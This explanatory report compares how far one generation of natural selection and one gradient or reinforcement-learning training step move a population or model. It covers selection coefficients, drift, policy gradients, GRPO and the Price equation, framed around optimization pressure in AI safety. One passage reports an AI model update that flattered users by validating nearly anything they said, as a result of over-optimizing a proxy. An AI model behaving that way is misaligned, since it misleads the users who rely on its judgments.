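# Comparing the strength of one step of natural selection with one step of gradient-based training

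## Background: what happens in one generation and in one training step

Natural selection changes a population because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. In gradient-based training, the method behind today's large AI models, a computer repeatedly calculates which small adjustment to the model's internal numbers would improve its score, then makes that adjustment. A single step of either process usually does very little. Natural selection still produced eyes and brains, which raises the question for AI safety of whether many small training steps also add up to strong optimization.

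People often cite evolution as a reason to answer yes, though how far the analogy holds is in dispute. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, describes a tradition running from Darwin to the geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, which held that selection is weak and needs very long periods to have much effect. The usual example is the eye, and Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, modelled how a light-sensitive patch could turn into a focused lens eye through many small improvements. Bell thinks the tradition went too far, because field studies often find strong selection. So even the premise that selection is weak in each generation needs checking before anyone applies it to AI.

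This report compares the optimization pressure of one step of each process, meaning how strongly the step shifts a population or a model toward higher-scoring variants. The term means little without a unit, and the units depend on how each process works.

### One generation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents.

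In a hypothetical population of 1,000 bacteria, 100 carry variant A and 900 carry variant B. Each bacterium reproduces by copying itself and passes its variant on to its descendants. Carriers of A leave, on average, 1% more offspring than carriers of B. This relative reproductive advantage per generation is called the selection coefficient, s, so here s = 0.01.

If every carrier of B leaves one descendant, the next generation has 900 carriers of B and, on average, 101 carriers of A. A's share rises from 10% to 101/1,001, or about 10.09%. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a variant's expected new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. Here that is 0.10 × 1.01 / 1.001. Only relative fitness affects the shares, so a richer food supply that doubled everyone's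 number of offspring would leave them unchanged.

Suppose the food supply holds the population at 1,000. Selection alone would then raise the expected number of carriers of A from 100 to 100.9 in the next generation. But offspring numbers also vary by chance, and some carriers will die young for reasons unrelated to A. In the standard Wright–Fisher model, each member of the new generation gets a parent at random, with fitter parents somewhat more likely to be chosen. The typical random fluctuation in this example is about 9.5 carriers, about ten times the gain from selection. Biologists call such random change in variant frequencies genetic drift.

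Drift matters less in large populations. With a million bacteria and the same 10% starting share, selection adds about 900 carriers of A in one generation, while the typical fluctuation is about 300. A population in which a few individuals produce most of the young fluctuates more than its head count suggests, so geneticists use the effective population size, N, the size of an idealised population that would show the same random fluctuation.

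If no new mutations arrive and A keeps its advantage, A eventually either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning it replaces all alternatives. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so even a beneficial one is usually lost. In a population of fixed size, a new variant with a small advantage has roughly a 37% chance of disappearing in its first generation, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. Smith and colleagues illustrate the long-run outcome with a simulated population of 20 in which the same beneficial mutation keeps arising. Its selection coefficient is 0.125, which is large, but each new copy has only about a one in four chance of reaching fixation.

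Variants that survive must persist across generations for changes to accumulate. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem for Darwin's theory in 1867. He argued that if offspring were a blend of their parents, a population would become uniform within a few generations and selection would have no variation left to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) explains that Gregor Mendel's work on peas resolved the problem. Parents pass on discrete units, called genes, which sexual reproduction shuffles without diluting. A variant that reaches fixation becomes the normal state of the population, and later mutations start from there.

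### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. To train the model, a developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For text prediction, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.

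For example, a toy model with a single weight, w, chooses between two answers, A and B. It gives A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), which is 10% when w = −2.197. If A is the correct answer, the loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30.

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Here it equals p − 1, or −0.9, so raising w lowers the loss. In one training step, the training program moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, w goes up by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the probability of A rises from 10% to about 10.08%. A large model's gradient has one number for each of its billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes these numbers together. Many training programs also rescale the movement of each weight according to its recent gradients, so the learning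 rate alone does not determine the size of a step.

One example is a poor guide to what the model should learn, so developers average the gradient over a batch of examples. If A is correct in eight examples of a batch of ten and B in the other two, the average gradient is −0.7. Another batch might split five and five, which gives −0.4. The choice of examples therefore introduces chance into training too, and larger batches reduce its effect.

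### One reinforcement-learning update

The toy model could learn from its loss because somebody knew the correct answer. For much of what developers want, such as a helpful reply or a working program, nobody has one correct output to copy, but a person or a program can score the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on these scores. In RL, the model is usually called a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs for each input.

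Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle in which the policy generates outputs and a grader scores them. In RL from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. For mathematics or code, the grader can be an automatic check of the result. The program then performs one RL update, changing the weights to make outputs with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. A run often repeats this cycle for thousands or millions of batches, with fresh outputs from the updated policy.

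The advantage of an output is its reward minus the average reward for that input. Suppose the toy model, still at 10% for A, produces one A and nine Bs. The grader gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.1, and the advantage is +0.9 for A and −0.1 for each B. For every output, the program computes the direction to move the weights that would make that output more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages the results over the batch. This second average is 0.09 here. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.0009, which raises the probability of A from 10% to about 10.008%.

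This is a tenth of the movement in the previous example, which had the same learning rate and starting point. The RL update is smaller because it depends on the policy sampling A, which happens only one time in ten. There is also a 35% chance that all ten answers are B, in which case every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the update changes nothing.

Developers have two common ways to keep RL from changing a model too much. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, restrains each round of updates. It compares each output's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band, it gives no further credit for pushing the ratio outward. To restrain change over the whole run, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the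 reward as the policy moves away from it. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models switch this penalty off. Without it, there is no explicit limit on how far the policy can move over the run, even if each step is small.

### Log-odds and KL divergence

Percentage-point changes are a poor way to compare such steps, because the same selective advantage produces different changes depending on how common the variant already is. With s = 0.01, one generation of selection raises a variant's frequency by 0.09 percentage points if it starts at 10%, by 0.25 points if it starts at 50%, and by 0.01 points if it starts at 99%.

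Log-odds remove this distortion. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −2.2 at 10%, zero at 50% and +2.2 at 90%. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* shows why this scale suits selection. Each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by the ratio of their fitnesses, here 1.01, whatever their current shares. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so every generation adds ln(1.01), or about 0.01, to the log-odds of A.

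The toy model's weight w is its log-odds. In log-odds, the generation of bacteria moved A by 0.00995, the training step by 0.009 and the RL update by 0.0009. The first two figures are close only because the examples use convenient numbers. Whether there is also a formal correspondence between the two processes is a separate question.

Log-odds compare one option with its alternatives, but a language model assigns probabilities to a huge number of possible outputs. Researchers compare whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q, it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outputs. The result is in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

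Suppose the reference model outputs A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and the trained policy outputs each 50% of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 nats, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to specify its direction.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. In one case it describes, someone draws outputs from a model until one falls in a chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the set's original probability, so accepting only A in the example gives a KL divergence of −ln(0.10), or 2.30 nats. The log-odds of A, by contrast, go to infinity as its probability approaches 100%. Because the two scales can make the same change look quite different,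 a figure for optimization pressure always needs its unit.

### Why the total matters

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In training, the measure is a proxy, a score that stands in for what the developers want, and raising it far enough can give them less of what they want.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its model GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The danger that Goodhart's law describes grows with the total distance that training on a proxy moves the model. Small steps reduce this danger only to the extent that they keep the total distance small.

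To compare evolution with training, we therefore first need to identify what in a training run corresponds to a selection coefficient, a population and a generation. We can then measure each kind of step in a common unit and add up the effects of many steps. We need to correct that sum because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while a gradient is computed from the loss, and because the target of either process may stay fixed or shift along the way. Only then can we judge the claim that small steps keep training safe.

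## Matching selection coefficients, populations and generations to training quantities

A policy's output probabilities and the shares of variants in a population both add up to 100%, so the easiest way to compare training with selection is to look at how much one training step changes the probabilities and how much one step of selection changes the shares.

### An update that matches selection exactly

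Suppose a training program multiplies each output's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely.

Take two outputs, A and B, whose rewards differ by Δ. The average reward affects both equally and cancels out, as does the rescaling, so one update multiplies the ratio of A to B by exp(ηΔ). One generation of selection multiplies the ratio of two variants by 1 + s. The two steps are therefore the same if

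s = exp(ηΔ) − 1.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward difference of 1, s is 0.01005. The match is exact at any step size and for any starting probability. The average reward cancels out for the same reason that doubling the food supply of all the bacteria left their shares unchanged.

On the biological side, the organisms must be haploid, meaning they carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. In organisms with two copies, fitness can depend on the combination, so a single selection coefficient s is not enough. The population must also be infinitely large, because a finite population can lose a variant by chance, whereas a policy stores a probability of 10% as a number and does not lose it this way.

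Computer scientists call this update exponential weights, or Hedge. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains that it is equivalent to the discrete-time version of replicator dynamics, the standard equations for how selection changes each variant's share of a population. In those equations, a variant's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the variant's fitness and the average fitness.

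A learning rate alone is a poor measure of the strength of selection, because rewards have no natural unit. If a developer doubles every reward and halves η, s in the formula stays the same.

### Why policy gradients are slow to raise rare outputs

Most RL on language models uses a different update, the policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score, called a logit, for each output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the log-odds of output A against output B are A's logit minus B's.

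Hennes and colleagues derive the update for this case. Each logit changes by η × probability × advantage. If A has probability p and B has probability 1 − p, A's advantage is (1 − p)Δ and B's is −pΔ. A's logit therefore rises by ηp(1 − p)Δ and B's falls by the same amount, so the log-odds of A rise by

2ηp(1 − p)Δ.

At p = 10%, with η = 0.01 and Δ = 1, this is 0.0018. The toy model in the background section moved half as much because it had a single weight, while this model has two logits that move in opposite directions.

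Selection raises the log-odds of rare and common genes equally fast. Under a policy gradient, the gain in the log-odds of an output A contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy produces A. This factor is close to zero when A is rare, because the program learns about A only when the policy produces it.

A program could imitate selection by dividing each update by the probability of the sampled output, to compensate for how rarely that output appears. If an output had a probability of 0.1%, its update would be multiplied by 1,000 whenever it was sampled. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out of the ordinary policy gradient but stays in the selection-like update. The policy gradient is therefore less noisy, though it is slower to change the probability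 of rare outputs.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm often used for mathematics and code, recovers part of the lost speed. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If A is correct and earns 1 while B earns 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is small when A is rare, so dividing by it enlarges the update. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO's average behaviour with a perfect grader and finds that the probability of a correct answer grows at the rate η[p(1 − p)]^1.5. The corresponding rate under selection is close to sp(1 − p).

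The table gives the gain in A's log-odds from one update, with η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and one logit per output. (Rad and colleagues use a single logit for both outputs, which would halve the GRPO figures.)

| Starting probability of A | Exponential update | Policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |

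A gene with s = 0.01 would gain about 0.01 in every row. At a starting probability of 0.1%, the policy gradient is 500 times slower. Anyone who models RL with a constant s will badly overestimate how quickly it picks up a rare behaviour.

The same factor affects which outputs become most common. Suppose two outputs, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, both receive a reward of 1, and everything else receives 0. Selection would keep two equally fit variants at a ratio of two to one, apart from drift. A policy gradient raises the first output's logit twice as much as the second's, so the gap between the logits widens with every update. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, too, the answer that starts out most probable among equally good ones eventually takes over. So if one style of answer replaces another during RL, it did not necessarily receive a higher reward.

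The slowness also matters when the best choice changes. Hennes and colleagues simulated a game in which a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the policy gradient had made tails improbable, and it was slow to make tails likely again. When they added a third option that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the exponential update's shortfall stayed constant.

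The mismatch disappears under the natural gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how far the probability distribution moves rather than how far the weights move. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) states that ordinary gradient ascent on the softmax weights of a mixture resembles replicator dynamics but doesn't quite reproduce them, whereas natural gradient ascent does.

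These formulas all assume that each output has its own logit. A real model generates an answer token by token, and all its answers depend on the same weights. An update that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of others, including some that were not in the batch. A rare correct answer can become more common because training rewarded similar answers to other questions. To account for these side effects, the comparison has to use traits and weights instead of lists of probabilities.

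### What plays the part of the learning rate

Biologists have a general equation for how the average of a trait changes, which George Price published in 1970. Write z for the trait, such as body mass, and w for relative fitness, meaning an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

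The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by the number of offspring. It is positive if, for example, mutations tend to increase the trait. The equation is a rearranged definition of the change in an average, so it holds for any population.

For the bacteria from the background section, let z be 1 for carriers of A and 0 for carriers of B, so the average of z is A's share. Offspring are exact copies of their parents, so the last term is zero. The covariance equals the variance of z multiplied by the slope of relative fitness on z, which is how much relative fitness rises per unit of z. The variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the slope is 0.01/1.001, or about 0.01. Their product is about 0.0009, the same gain of 0.09 percentage points as before.

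The selection coefficient s affects the change in A's share only through the slope. A gains so little at a share of 99% because the variance there is only 0.0099, while the slope is almost the same. If all the bacteria carried A, selection would have no variation to act on, and A's share would stay the same however large s was.

The biologist Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once:

Δz̄ = G∇ ln W.

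Here z̄ is a list of trait averages, and ∇ ln W lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait. G is a matrix with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives this equation from Price's by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the last term of Price's equation, and that fitness is close to linear over the range of traits in the population.

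Suppose that in a population of birds, an extra gram of body mass raises fitness by 2%. If the heritable variance in mass is 1 square gram, average mass rises by 0.02 grams per generation. If it is 4 square grams, average mass rises by 0.08 grams, although the advantage of each gram is the same. Suppose also that some genes affect both mass and wing length, with a covariance of 0.5 gram-millimetres. Average wing length then rises by 0.01 millimetres per generation, even if longer wings bring no benefit. Similarly, an update to shared weights in a neural network changes outputs that were not rewarded.

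If low loss is matched to high log-fitness, the gradient in gradient descent corresponds to the fitness slope, and the learning rate corresponds to G, the population's heritable variation. Predicting how fast a population will respond to selection requires both s and G, just as predicting how far a training step will go requires both the gradient and the learning rate.

The learning rate was part of s in the exponential update, but it takes the place of variance when the comparison is about weights, because a model has only one value for each weight and so no variance. The exponential update describes the probabilities of outputs. There the policy has its own variance, p(1 − p), and η determines how much an extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability.

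Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds these parallels into a single formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

θ stands for the traits or the weights. The force, f, is the slope of performance, and the metric, M, determines how far a given force moves θ in each direction. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. In plain gradient descent it is the learning rate, the same in every direction, and in Newton's method it is the inverse of the curvature, so that steps are longer where the slope changes slowly. The bias, b, covers changes that do not come from the current force. One example is momentum, which carries an optimizer onward in the direction of its past steps. The last term, ξ, is random noise. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, adjusts M for each weight according to the size of its past gradients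 and adds momentum through b.

The formula applies to a single model as well as to a population because, as the variance becomes small, the slope that best fits the individuals in a population becomes the gradient at one point. Frank acknowledges that the formula is a way of dividing up change, so it is true by construction. It is useful for translating terms between the two fields, but it cannot show that evolution and Adam are equally fast or find similar solutions.

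### When mutation and selection follow a gradient

A separate proof is needed to show that blind mutation and selection would lead a neural network along the path of gradient descent. Several such proofs exist, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) considers selection alone, in an infinite population with a fixed set of variants, constant fitness, and no mutation or drift. Selection then changes each variant's share of the population exactly along the natural gradient of mean fitness. If the traits follow a normal distribution, their averages obey Lande's equation. Over longer periods near a fitness peak, the movement approaches a step of Newton's method. But as the population nears the peak, selection reduces the variance it depends on, and without mutation or recombination (the shuffling of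 genes between parents) no new variants arise. A learning rate does not shrink in this way, because the developer decides how it changes.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a single network rather than a population. At each step, a program mutates the network by adding a small random number to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with probability exp(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU. Under this rule from physics, called Metropolis acceptance, a larger β makes the program less likely to keep a change that raises the loss. When the mutations are very small, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. As in Lande's equation, the speed depends on the amount of variation.

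The random movement in each step can be much larger than the movement down the gradient. With σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the learning rate is 0.0005, so a weight with a gradient of 1 moves about 0.0005 per step down the gradient and about 0.01 at random. Only the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent closely. Whitelam and colleagues also treat the strictest case, in which the program rejects every change that raises the loss. The average movement still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. Their simulations of shallow and deep networks show that the correspondence with gradient descent still holds when the mutations are small but not infinitesimal.

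A similar argument works for a simple model of reproduction. A parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent, with the fitter more likely to succeed. On average, successful mutations point in the direction of the fitness gradient, provided that:

- the fitness function never changes;
- the genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction and extremely small;
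- organisms do not exchange genes.

The result extends to larger populations that exchange genes, as long as all lineages eventually mix and the mutations are too small to affect one another's benefits. Real organisms violate all of these conditions to some degree, because their genomes are sequences of discrete bases, their fitness depends on their neighbours, and their populations split into species.

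Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from the mutational landscape model, an established model in population genetics that describes a population that was well adapted until its environment changed. They assume haploid organisms, selection much stronger than drift (Ns far above 1) and mutations rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Their algorithm tries N random changes to a network's weights and keeps the best. As N goes to infinity and the size of the changes goes to zero, this converges to a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of examples. For sexual organisms, they count all the generations a mutation needs to spread through the population as a single generation. A training step in this proof may therefore correspond to a great many biological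 generations.

Small-step proofs keep arriving at the gradient because of what they assume about mutations. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and too small for the curvature of the landscape to matter, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must point along it. Almost any method that favours improvements would follow the gradient on average under these conditions, so the fact that two methods both do so is weak evidence that they behave alike in other ways.

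Critics of these equivalences object that the noise in real SGD differs from the noise produced by random mutation. If two weights have an average gradient of zero, but every training example pushes them either both up or both down, each SGD step moves them together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction make them drift independently. Critics also object that SGD's learning rate does not depend on the gradient, whereas the effective learning rate in the model with one parent and two offspring depends on how steep the gradient is. The proofs also do not apply to the fairly large steps with which SGD works well in practice.

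Defenders can answer that a more realistic model of evolution would have correlated noise too. If the environment varies between generations, a dry year may favour several traits together, just as a batch of examples can push several weights together. They can add that a learning rate that depends on the gradient is not unusual, since Adam and other popular optimizers rescale their steps according to past gradients. This seems a good defence of the broad claim that selection belongs to the same family as gradient methods. But methods in that family differ a great deal. Adam often trains networks much faster than plain SGD, and the two can reach different solutions. The proofs support conclusions about the average direction of change, but predicting speed or the final solution requires other evidence.

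### Deriving the noise from evolution

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it sorts the parts of an algorithm into categories without showing whether any evolutionary process could produce them. Grimmer wants to derive the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the formula. He also objects that Whitelam and colleagues take their noise term from the physics of heat, and that Kucharavy and colleagues cover only methods that treat all directions alike.

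Grimmer considers an infinite asexual population whose genomes are lists of continuous numbers, and follows one group of related individuals within it. Selection moves the group's average by its variance, V, times the slope of log-fitness. Mutation then adds a fixed amount of variance, μ². To stop the variance from growing forever, the modeller divides the group into smaller ones and follows one of them at random. Its average will differ from that of the larger group, and this random jump is the noise. To a close approximation, its variance is

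W = μ² − (change in V).

Suppose V is 0.010 and mutation adds 0.001 to it per generation. If V stays at 0.010, the noise has a variance of 0.001. If V falls to 0.008, the variance of the noise rises to 0.003, because the smaller groups are more spread out around the average of the larger one. V can rise to at most 0.011, where there is no noise. Since V is the learning rate in this model, lowering the learning rate adds noise, and mutation limits how quickly the learning rate can rise.

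With noise of this kind, SGD and many more elaborate optimizers become faithful simulations of asexual evolution. Grimmer's result goes beyond that of Kucharavy and colleagues by letting these optimizers use a different V in each direction. Adam is not a faithful simulation because its momentum keeps it moving in its previous direction when the gradient drops to zero, while a population without fitness differences can move only at random. Grimmer's modified version widens the group along the direction of past gradients, so past progress can amplify selection but not replace it. It also sets V from past gradients only, because the group's variance cannot depend on a slope that selection has not yet acted on. In a standard test with a narrow, curved ridge, the modified Adam still reached the peak.

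Grimmer's criticism of Frank is fair if the aim is to simulate evolution, but Frank's formula is good enough for translating terms between the two fields. Grimmer's result does not show that ordinary training is a form of evolution, since developers do not add noise according to his rule. No one knows how closely the noise in natural evolution resembles the noise in SGD. Vanchurin points out that biologists have measured the variances and covariances of traits many times but have never directly measured the noise that his equations require.

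### Why batch size is not population size

The most misleading of the common matches pairs the effective population size, N, with the batch size in training, although both reduce random fluctuation when they are large.

If one of ten bacteria carries A and there is no selection, the Wright–Fisher model gives a 35% chance that none of the next ten inherits A. A is then gone unless a new mutation recreates it. The toy RL model from the background section has the same 35% chance of drawing a batch without A, but after such a batch the policy still produces A 10% of the time.

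A population's variants exist only in its members, whereas a batch is a temporary sample that the program uses to estimate the direction of a weight update, and the weights remain after the program discards it. The learning rate also shrinks the effect of an unlucky batch. Among the ten bacteria, A's share typically fluctuates by about 9.5 percentage points in one generation, while in the toy RL model, variation between batches typically changes A's probability by about 0.006 percentage points.

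The batch size should therefore not be used as N in formulas from population genetics, such as the condition that selection outweighs drift when Ns is well above 1. In the exact match with the exponential update, the policy corresponds to an infinite population, whatever the batch size. For Kucharavy and colleagues, N is the number of random changes the program tries before it keeps the best one. Grimmer's noise does not depend on N, because his total population is infinite. A closer biological counterpart to a batch would be the range of conditions a generation happens to face. Selection under only a few conditions gives a poor estimate of which traits are best in the long run, much as a small batch gives a poor estimate of the gradient.

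Mutation is also hard to match to a training quantity. Sampling from a policy produces varied outputs, but only ones to which the policy already gives some probability. In the model of Rad and colleagues, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but an output with a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost certainly not appear in any batch. If such an output becomes common, updates to shared weights have usually raised its probability along with that of other outputs. Biological mutation does not depend on the success of similar variants in this way.

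| In evolution | In training | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient, s | exp(ηΔ) − 1, with the exponential update | Exact | Each step multiplies the ratio of two shares by the same amount |
| Selection coefficient, s | exp(2ηp(1 − p)Δ) − 1, with a softmax policy gradient | Approximate | The value falls towards zero as an output becomes rare |
| Heritable variance in a population's traits | Learning rate, including any adjustment for each weight | Approximate | Both multiply a slope, but selection uses up variance, while developers set the learning rate |
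| Effective population size, N | Batch size | Misleading | A small population can lose a variant for good; a small batch only gives a poor estimate |
| Mutation | Random changes to the weights | Approximate | The match works for very small changes, but ordinary gradient training makes no such changes |
| Mutation | Sampling of varied outputs | Misleading | Sampling cannot add an output that the policy is unable to produce |
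| Generation | One exponential update | Exact | Both change the shares once, by the same rule |
| Generation | One step of SGD | Approximate | One step may correspond to all the generations that a mutation needs to spread |

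## Measuring the strength of one generation of selection

Measuring the strength of one generation of selection requires both the selection coefficient, s, and the effective population size, N. The selection coefficient corresponds roughly to a learning rate times a difference in reward, while the effective population size determines the amount of random drift. A 1% advantage in offspring matters little in a population of ten, where drift is strong, but a great deal in a population of ten thousand.

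### When selection outweighs drift

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a variant with a constant advantage eventually reaches fixation. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives his formula as

P = (1 − e^(−2cNsp)) / (1 − e^(−2cNs)),

where p is the variant's starting share and c is the number of copies of each gene that an organism carries.

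Humans and most other animals are diploid, so c is 2. A new mutation in a diploid population starts as one copy among 2N, so p is 1/(2N). Suppose N = 10,000 and each copy of the mutation gives an advantage of s = 0.01. The numerator is then 1 − e^(−0.02), or 0.0198, and the denominator is almost exactly 1. The mutation therefore has about a 2% chance of fixation and a 98% chance of being lost. A neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness, is as likely to reach fixation as any of the other 19,999 copies, so its chance is 1/20,000, or 0.00005. Selection makes fixation about 400 times as likely.

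The chance of fixation is close to 2s, a rule of thumb that goes back to Haldane. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring, about 1 in the Wright–Fisher model. If a few individuals produce most of the young and the variance is 4, the chance of fixation for s = 1% falls from 2% to 0.5%.

Nearly all the risk of losing the mutation comes while it is rare. Once it reaches a share of 1%, or 200 copies, Kimura's formula gives it a 98% chance of spreading to the whole population.

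In a population of only ten diploids, the same mutation has a 6% chance of fixation, compared with 5% for a neutral one, so selection hardly changes the outcome. The two populations differ in the product Ns, which is 100 in the large one and 0.1 in the small one. The table shows how the chance of fixation, relative to that of a neutral mutation, depends on Ns.

| Ns | Beneficial mutation | Equally harmful mutation |
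|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 40 | practically 0 |

Selection starts to outweigh drift when Ns, the population size times the selection coefficient, is around 1. Well below that, a slightly harmful mutation spreads to the whole population almost as often as a slightly useful one.

Geneticists rely on this when they simulate large populations. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, explain that a population of 1,000 with s = 0.1 can stand in for one of 10,000 with s = 0.01. Ns is the same in both, so the smaller population changes in nearly the same way, but ten times faster. This fails when the rescaled s becomes too large. Shrinking a population a hundredfold would turn a harmful mutation with s = −0.1 into one with s = −10, which is meaningless because fitness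 cannot fall by more than 100%. They also define s as the advantage of carrying two copies of a variant over carrying none. Under this common definition, the 2s rule becomes s if one copy gives half the advantage.

A selection coefficient (s) of 1% supports the argument that natural selection is weak only if the population size (N) is small enough for drift to outweigh selection. People who make this argument often quote s without N.

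A mutation that survives its early generations spreads at a fairly predictable speed, because its log-odds rise by about s per generation. They are −9.9 when there is one copy among 20,000 and +9.9 when only one copy of the alternative is left. If s is 0.01, this rise of 19.8 takes about 2,000 generations, of which only about 440 take the mutation from 10% to 90%. The true average is somewhat shorter, because the mutations that survive tend to be those that happened to spread quickly at first.

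### How strong selection is in nature

To measure selection on a trait rather than a gene, biologists usually report a slope, which is how much fitness, or a substitute such as litter size, changes when the trait increases by one standard deviation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* uses slopes from 2,720 populations, rescaled so that nearly all lie between 0 and 1. The median of the fitted distribution is about 0.08, and roughly two-thirds of the slopes fall between 0.02 and 0.25. The sample leaves out populations with a slope of zero or less, so it doesn't show how often selection on a trait is absent.

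Selection on a single gene is usually much weaker than selection on a trait, because many genes affect each trait. If an extra standard deviation of body size brings 8% more offspring, a gene copy that adds a twentieth of a standard deviation has an s of only about 0.004. Selection on most of the genes involved can therefore be weak even when field studies find strong selection on the trait, as Bell notes they often do.

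*Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* found in a meta-analysis of field studies that the slopes were about as steep in small populations as in large ones. Selection still achieves less in small populations because drift is stronger there.

The best direct measurements of selection on human genes come from ancient DNA. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. For each of 9.7 million variants, it tested whether a constant selection coefficient predicted the variant's frequency better than ancestry alone. It found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. The median strength of selection at these places was 0.86%, ranging from 0.43% to 4.3%, and the standard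 error was typically 0.17%.

With N = 10,000, a round figure often used for humans, the median corresponds to an Ns of 86. An advantage of this size would be too small to notice in any one family, but it is far above the level at which drift outweighs selection.

These figures describe only selection strong enough to detect. Akbari and colleagues infer more than 3,800 cases in total, excluding one heavily selected region of immune genes, when they use a looser threshold at which about half the hits would be false. These counts depend heavily on the sample and method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 significant signals.

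Selection on a gene can also reverse. One variant of the gene TYK2, which greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with an s of 2.3%. It then fell to about 3%, with an s of −1.9%. A coefficient measured over a few thousand years therefore may not hold for a whole sweep.

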